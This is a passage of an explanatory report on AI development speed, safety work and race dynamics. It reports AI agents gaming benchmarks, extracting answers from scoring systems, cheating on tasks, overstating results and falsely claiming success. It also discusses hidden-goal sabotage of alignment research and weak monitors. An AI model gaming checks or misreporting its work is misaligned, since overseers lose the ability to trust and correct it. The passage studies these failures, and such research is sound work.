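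In a direct comparison, structures that several teams were known to be working on at once took about five months less than others, but their quality was no lower. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the races they fear, which recorded races measure poorly. They therefore compared human proteins with other proteins, because human proteins attract more competition for reasons that they think have little to do with difficulty. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and that difference was associated with an estimated two months less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. Taken literally, these estimates imply that going from no chance of a race to certainty would cut more than five years from projects that average less than two years. Hill and Stein note that such an extreme change never occurs in their data, but the size of the estimate suggests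 that recorded races capture only a small part of the competition, or that human proteins differ in some other way.

They also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields which, unlike the online race, randomly varied how competitive an imagined project was. Scientists said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if the project was very competitive. However, the experiment recorded only what they said they would do.

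Later teams usually repeated the work on rushed structures and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated total cost of $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take more time.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines without competing against another regulator, so its deadlines are evidence about a shortage of time without a race. In 1992, Congress allowed the agency to collect large fees from drug companies in exchange for faster decisions, which gave it more money and less time for each review.

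In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A problem counted as serious if the drug was withdrawn or got a "black box" warning on its label. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the figures. One of its officials added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

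That July, Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, and said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. These percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a handful of corrections can change the result considerably. Only 28 percent of the drugs in these figures count as near the deadline, so Carpenter and the FDA official apparently also defined "just before" differently.

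Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. Approvals clustered just before deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm arises in the last stage of a review, when the agency must settle the drug's label and risk management plan.

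Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both, the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, had a reason to defend the agency, but Carpenter also had a published result to defend. One alternative explanation is that drugs with doubtful safety take longer to review, so they would reach the deadline because they are risky, even if the deadline did no harm.

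Evidence from other countries favours Carpenter's side. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Those drugs were later associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the ones regulators had rushed most. The approval date doesn't itself make a drug dangerous, so deadlines may well make reviews less careful. But regulators may also leave difficult cases until the end of the month, and the size of the effect at the FDA is uncertain.

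### Small stakes and recoverable errors

A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of competition by giving only some people a rival. The online race didn't do this, and its players could win only a few pounds. In the field studies, people risked their careers or made decisions that affected patients, but nobody randomly assigned scientists to races or drugs to deadlines. Hill and Stein come closest to combining real stakes with a good comparison. Their result supports the theory but suggests a milder response than in some of the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the weaker team drops all its precautions, whereas the biologists Hill and Stein studied took about a fifth less time and did somewhat worse work.

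In both field settings, people could correct many of the mistakes later. Another team could redo a poor structure, and a regulator could add a warning or withdraw a drug, but only after the drug had harmed some patients. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that shortens the testing of a new model, and it can correct that mistake only if the model does no irreversible damage first.

It is hard to say whether people would be more careful if their mistakes were permanent. AI developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they have a personal reason for caution that a biologist who publishes a poor structure doesn't have. But biologists hurried even though the database publishes scores that show colleagues how good their work is. No such score exists for how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe, so an AI company could cut its safety work without outsiders noticing.

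## Measurements of how far AI research has been automated

In the growth models, acceleration begins when AI does most of the work of AI research. Since the summer of 2026, developers and outside testers have published several measurements of how close AI is to that point. These groups mostly agree that AI now does much of this work, but they disagree about how much this has sped up AI progress.

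### The steps that stay slow

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The categories are deciding what to work on, designing experiments, writing code and preparing data, running the training, analysing the results, and sharing findings with colleagues. A new idea reaches a finished model only after people or AI have done all of this work.

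Suppose that AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast as people did, and that people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for the automated part and 20 for the rest, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would go only five times as fast. The share of the project's time spent on the steps left to people rises from 20 percent to 71 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) predicts the same shift, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the bottleneck.

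The example assumes that every project contains the same steps in the same proportions, which may be too pessimistic. A team that can set up experiments with little effort might try twenty ideas instead of arguing about which three are best, replacing some human judgment with automated work. But automating the coding would not shorten a training run that takes three weeks on the available chips.

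The share of code that AI writes is probably the most familiar measure, but it is a poor guide to the speed of research. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported in May that the vast majority of people he met at frontier labs now code entirely through AI. If coding used to fill 40 percent of a project and now takes no time, the project goes at most 1.7 times as fast, because the rest of the work remains. The share also has almost no room left to rise, so it would change little even in a year when progress doubled.

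### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures about its own research. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organization, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also includes time agents spend on runs that fail.

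According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

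How much time agents save depends on what happens when they fail. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the person has to redo every failed task, a success rate of 23 percent cuts the average time from 3 hours to 2.8. A success rate of 46 percent cuts it to 2.1 hours, making the work 1.4 times as fast. These figures are invented, but they show how agents can go from nearly useless to quite useful without a dramatic rise in their success rate.

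Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can understate agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents get better, or overstate it if they learn to delegate only what agents are good at. OpenAI's September figures are also limited because an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In those figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months involved at least one human intervention.

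None of this measures how fast OpenAI's models are improving. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so agents may not be the main reason. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these metrics suggest. But its researchers evidently find the agents worth using. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 a day by the time of the November report.

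### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. They worked there for eleven weeks until the end of October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

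The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the results may not carry over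 to messier work.

Outsiders can't check most of this and have to rely on METR's judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason for a company in a race.

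In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but it can matter when a company has attached a threshold to a number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

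In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its survey of how staff used AI provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Benchmark scores avoid this last problem because they don't rely on self-reports.

### Choosing experiments

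If AI can write the code but compute for experiments is scarce, progress depends heavily on picking the right experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. The eight tasks involved work such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models.

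Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits but designed their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that matched that attempt's final score after 20 hours instead of 40 would have a compute multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. The interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so even the slowest rate in that range is much faster than the earlier one.

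The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no such change. The two trends can differ because most of the gains in an experiment come early. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, and a model is always 0.1 ahead. The model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2, but it finishes only 10 percent higher. The saving in compute is valuable to a developer short of chips, but less so if the next advance needs a result that nobody could reach by running the same kind of experiment for longer.

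Other parts of the study also suggest slower progress. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. Good predictions would let a developer skip many experiments and so get around a shortage of compute. The models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, but at the current rate they won't close 90 percent of it until October 2030. Real research rarely comes with a clear score, and in versions of four tasks that didn't tell the models how they would be scored, their multipliers fell by about half, although the drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks.

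Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, and forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention. Statistical judgment was a clearer weakness. The best human experts first measured how much results varied from run to run and later ignored improvements smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

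TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which may be the hardest step to automate. On a related question in safety research, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which of two proposals was better 60 percent of the time. The estimated rate for another researcher was 77 percent, and chance would give 50 percent.

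When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better research taste alone would produce accelerating progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It applies a trend less than a year old, measured on single chips, to data centres.

### Open-ended research

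Two other tests from 2026 gave agents problems closer to real research, and the agents did badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

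In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents worked on two research questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they fit the pattern in the bottleneck example, where the laborious part is automated and the rest isn't good enough to use.

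*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks of automated research are misleading because they cover only narrow tasks with easily verifiable answers. TasteVal is open to the same criticism, though it is less narrow than most. Agents' overstated write-ups are a separate problem. If an agent's account of its own results is unreliable, a person has to check them, which is slow.

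Research may have accelerated despite these failures, since an agent that can't invent a training method might still save a lot of time for the people who can. But the failures make it unlikely that AI in mid-2026 could have carried on the research by itself, which the growth models require for a full intelligence explosion.

### Time horizons and benchmark trends

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete at a given success rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and uses it to find the lengths at which the model should succeed 50 or 80 percent of the time. The 80 percent horizon is always much shorter and is the better guide to what a developer could delegate without checking.

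Time horizons become harder to measure as models improve. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. By then it had increased the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. METR's forecast of 99 percent automation around 2032 dates from February, so it doesn't reflect what METR later found at Anthropic.

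The writer Ramez Naam thinks time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with success rates inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

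That comparison is probably too harsh. Every benchmark task has a solution, but researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, an objection Naam discusses. If one request in six were impossible, an agent would have to complete 96 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. OpenAI's agents also complete 46 percent of tasks that take two to four hours, roughly fifteen times as long as 12 minutes. This slow decline in success suggests that many failures have little to do with task length. Still, even if the gap were only a third as large, a benchmark horizon of a day would not justify leaving an agent alone for a day.

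Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the ECI has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without that ability had improved by 6 points a year. As of August 2026, the pace showed no recent change. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but both could be true if Anthropic was catching up with the frontier. For example, if the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a developer that starts 10 points behind and catches up in a year has risen by 24 points, 1.7 times as fast as the frontier, even though the frontier has not accelerated. METR suggests two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

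A straight line on the index doesn't mean that research is going at a steady speed, because nobody knows whether the next 14 points are as hard to gain as the last 14. If they are harder, researchers must be getting faster to keep the line straight. A bend in the line wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause, since the jump from 6 to 14 points a year came with a new kind of model, well before agents did much research.

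### Readings that would show time running short

The measurements make it likely that AI has sped up research at the leading developers, by anywhere from a little to about twofold. They don't yet show that the speed-up leads to further speed-ups, though some people already extrapolate as if it does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all the work of improving AI, possibly less than a year away.

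Doubling the speed of progress once halves the remaining time, but repeated doublings shorten it much more. If dangerous systems are ten years away at the old pace, they are five years away at a steady twofold speed. They are about 2.2 years away if the speed is twofold now and doubles every year. The speed today is the same in both cases, but repeating METR's assessment a year later would distinguish them, because the measured speedup would be about 2 in the first case and about 4 in the second.

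The second reading would be most alarming if several developers showed it, if it held for work without clear answers, and if compute had not grown faster in the meantime. Until then, the steps people still do deserve closer attention than the share of code. In the bottleneck example, automating 95 percent of the work instead of 80 percent would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 times to 6.9 times. OpenAI already tracks the kinds of work its agents do, and in August high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

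## Experiments in which AI does the safety research

An intelligence explosion would leave little calendar time for safety work, but it would also give developers a huge number of AI systems that can do research. If these systems sped up safety work as much as capability research, a takeoff of a few months could allow as much safety work as several ordinary years. This is the strongest reply to the claim that time will run out. Anthropic tested parts of this argument in two experiments in 2026. Its AI agents did well, but they worked on problems where they could use a score to measure their success.

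### From Leike's proposal to Carlsmith's essays

In March 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He argued that people may not be able to solve the whole alignment problem, but they could try to build an AI that helps them find better solutions. Each generation of AI would then help align the next, which would be easier than aligning a superintelligence in one step. In July 2023 this became the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team wanted to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years, according to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

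The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the argument in two essays in 2025. The first, *AI for AI safety*, calls for directing frontier AI labour to safety. In the second, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up capability research, which produces better AI. In the other, AI that people can safely use speeds up safety work, which lets them safely use more capable AI. He is most frightened by scenarios in which the first loop runs at full speed while safety still depends on "slow, scarce humans".

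Carlsmith's target is an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that description, so this AI can't be harder to build, and he thinks it is much easier. If people could align a superintelligence without help, they could therefore finish sooner by building this AI first, and they might be able to build it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence alone. He also expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of top-level alignment research. If so, developers would have an AI with the necessary ability before it was too late, and the difficulty would be getting it to do the research safely and honestly.

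He says people have to be able to evaluate the research, the AI must not be secretly working against them (or they must get good work from it anyway), and developers have to provide enough time, compute and staff. He thinks there is "a real shot" at success but that failure on any of these three conditions is plausible. Anthropic gives much the same reason for its own work, that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

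### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People who supervise AI more capable than themselves face a similar problem. The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student about four billion. In the main task, the teacher and student judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The student learned from training examples labelled by the teacher, some of them incorrectly.

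The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 65 percent with the teacher's labels scores 0.25, and one that reaches 79 percent scores 0.95.

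Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, working a total of 800 hours for about $18,000. One simple method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on the rest.

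The comparison isn't quite fair to the people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week have 112 hours, about a seventh of what the agents had. The agents could also check their score as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 probably comes from picking lucky runs. But 800 hours of research for $18,000 is cheap, and a developer could buy a lot more of it.

People still contributed by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents also did worse when given a fixed workflow.

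The agents sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem. On a maths task, one ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer, which was usually right. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring system. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts, but none of them had predicted the tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

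Wen and colleagues then tested the agents' methods on maths and coding tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human-tuned methods' coding score. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which could be chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method used in this test the agents' most effective, but the method described in the full report had scored only 0.78 on the original task. The 0.97 method may therefore never have been tested at that scale.

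Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted the method badly to Sonnet 4, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own judgments. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop those ideas. This would be a serious weakness during a takeoff period, because developers would want to find methods cheaply on small models and use them on the largest ones.

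### Ten failures with benchmarks

A second experiment had better results on this point. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. In each attempt, an agent could train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. Each method was scored on three to five public benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden to check whether the improvement was real.

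For all ten failures, the top method also improved the hidden benchmark. The leading methods that the researchers selected still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to optimize several benchmarks at once, which seems to matter, because methods developed on only one didn't carry over.

The agents again beat people. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that did better than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. But each person had at most eight hours and no chance to test and revise an idea, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that cheap trial and error works, as an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid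 to people. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve the results.

They also tried something closer to Leike's plan, in which a weaker model aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one reached an alignment score of 65 percent in simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training. That is impressive for 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to improve results on the same kind of test that produced the score. The test covered only the ten failures, so the result provides little evidence about problems that nobody had listed.

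### Work with a score and work without one

Both experiments used problems that suit automation. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge whether it has succeeded. In the first, success means that a number goes up. Much capability research is like this, because a developer can train a model, run a benchmark and try again. The second is normal science, in which researchers test hypotheses with experiments or check proofs. The third is conceptual research, where people can do little except think hard about whether an argument is right, as in philosophy. He puts a lot of alignment research in the second group and some in the third.

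Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They point out that nobody can safely measure how a powerful AI would behave if it had the opportunity to do serious harm, which is what alignment research is ultimately about. Developers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system. People's judgment on such questions is often systematically wrong, and an agent that learns from it will make the same errors.

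If less of safety research than of capability research comes with a score, the same agents will speed it up less. In the earlier bottleneck example, AI did 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, which made research about 3.6 times as fast. If capability research speeds up that much but only half of safety research is scorable, safety research goes about 1.8 times as fast, and researchers complete about half as much safety work as before for each step in capability. These percentages are invented, and neither experiment measured them. The real ones matter a great deal because the agents in both experiments were good at scorable work, which capability research has more of.

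Carlsmith has two answers to the problem of judging AI's research. First, the problem also slows down the automation of capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to solve it. Second, agents that can do experiments could run a vast number of them on the problem, for example to find out which methods of supervising AI are effective. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong training will produce agents that can judge less clear-cut work.

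The first answer is weaker than it looks. A mistake in capability research usually produces a disappointing model, and the developer tries again, but a mistake about whether a very capable AI is safe may not allow a second attempt. Carlsmith himself warns that the commercial solutions could arrive too late in an intelligence explosion. The second seems more promising because those experiments would have measurable results, but somebody would still have to judge whether a supervision method that worked on tested problems will work on a more capable system.

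### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues worry more about agents that produce convincing research with serious mistakes in it than about agents that fail to find a way to align the next model. When agents fail, the developer knows that the work isn't done and can wait. A developer convinced by flawed research releases the model without realizing that it has still done too little safety work.

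They give several reasons why such mistakes could be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive are the ones people tend to overlook. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For example, an agent might name a test file in a way that lets the model know it is being tested. Later, the research may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

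Mistakes by AI researchers are also more likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 percent, and adding more studies based on that assumption wouldn't bring it below that.

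The experiments suggest that agents converge a lot on similar methods, though human researchers share assumptions too. In the August experiment, 98 percent of the methods for making models less sycophantic had the model learn from its own better answers. This did no obvious harm because the benchmarks tested every attempt. Without a benchmark, agreement among a hundred agents may be little stronger evidence than a single agent's opinion.

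Errors could also be deliberate, since an AI with hidden goals might sabotage alignment research or do it less well than it could. Carlsmith thinks people would then need much stronger ways of checking the work, because deliberate errors, unlike ordinary mistakes, would be designed to get past the checks. Neither experiment tested this. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, and in two thirds of those cases the agent had just resubmitted an unchanged model, which might score higher by chance. They note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

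### How often agents cheat

Agents can produce unreliable research even without hidden goals. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five frontier models in a UK AI Security Institute test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Epoch AI's agents similarly overstated their results in their write-ups.

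The newest figures on cheating by AI agents vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

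This partly supports the reply, because it shows that a capable agent can cheat rarely. But a research project consists of many tasks. At 0.8 percent per task, a project with 100 tasks has about a 55 percent chance of containing at least one instance of cheating, if the tasks are as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios and the instances are independent. Most instances would be harmless or easy to catch. The rate may also be higher on hard research problems, some of which an agent can't solve. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time.

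### When people have to check the work

Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. But as agents get faster, even a small amount of checking limits the overall speed. In the earlier toy calculation, safety work had to go 18 times as fast for the last six months. The same staff can't reach that speed if they need more than about 6 percent of the original working time to check the results, however fast the agents are.

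A developer could hire more reviewers, check only a sample, or have AI check the work. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on AI. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. The monitor for forbidden shortcuts was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the agents used, so it might miss the same errors they did.

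More elaborate schemes, known as scalable oversight, divide a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. For example, he finds it hard to imagine average online gig workers judging new string theory research, even with this help. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will still require expert judgment, and that existing schemes have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

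People could also judge the agent instead of each piece of work, by testing it on problems with known answers and then trusting it on similar problems without them. Carlsmith thinks this could be very powerful as long as the AI isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure whether the agent's reliability has carried over to the problems without known answers, which are the ones that matter.

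Carlsmith suggests that agents could keep working while people review the results and intervene only when they find a problem. That would remove much of the delay, but it requires people to notice problems, and this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent's misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

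### How much faster, how early and with how much compute

Suppose that dangerous AI is D years away at the old pace of capability research, and that making it safe would take W years at the old pace of safety work. If AI makes capability research c times as fast and safety work s times as fast, researchers complete s × D/c years' worth of safety work before the dangerous system exists. This is enough if

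s/c ≥ W/D

If AI speeds up capability research, safety work that would have finished just in time without AI has to speed up by the same factor. If dangerous AI was five years away and safety work needed ten, safety work has to speed up by twice that factor. Speeding up both equally doesn't remove an existing shortage of time, because safety work would still need the same multiple of the time available.

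Chen and colleagues think that automating work on well-understood failures may be practical soon, while Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress in training agents to make the judgments that are hardest to check. Both can be right, since they are discussing different work. Neither of Anthropic's experiments measured how much AI speeds up a company's safety research overall, so nobody can compare their results directly with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before.

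It also matters when safety work speeds up. If D is 5 and capability research becomes ten times as fast, the dangerous system arrives in six months. If safety work speeds up by the same factor at the same time, researchers complete 5 years' worth before then. If it speeds up three months later, they complete only 2.75, and if it speeds up three months before capability research does, they complete 7.25. Carlsmith's plan to automate experimental safety research first could provide this head start, and the 2026 experiments suggest that some of that automation is possible now. The judgments that are hardest to automate may come last, when the agents are more capable and deliberate sabotage would be more dangerous.

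Agents also need compute to run and to carry out experiments. The April experiment cost little, and the August one needed only half an hour of training per attempt. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when an AI has been working on its own for days, which is one reason they think alignment may improve more slowly than capability. In August, each agent made about 30 attempts per failure. If each attempt took three days, making 30 in a row would take three months. Extra chips would help only if other agents could usefully try different ideas at the same time.

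Automation could even reduce safety's share of research labour without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose a tenth of a developer's researchers work on safety, but safety gets only a twentieth of the developer's compute. Once AI does the research, the amount of labour depends on compute, so safety's share falls to a twentieth. Carlsmith thinks developers would simply have to spend the money and make the time, and that holding back capability research remains extremely important even if agents can do alignment research well.

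## Records of the money, staff and computing that go to safety

The share of computing that goes to safety will matter more as AI takes over research, but no leading developer appears to publish it. The public records include philanthropic grants, a few government programmes, and the safety papers that companies release. Together they show that safety funding is growing fast but is still small compared with the cost of developing AI, though it is harder to tell whether it is too small.

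### Grants and government programmes

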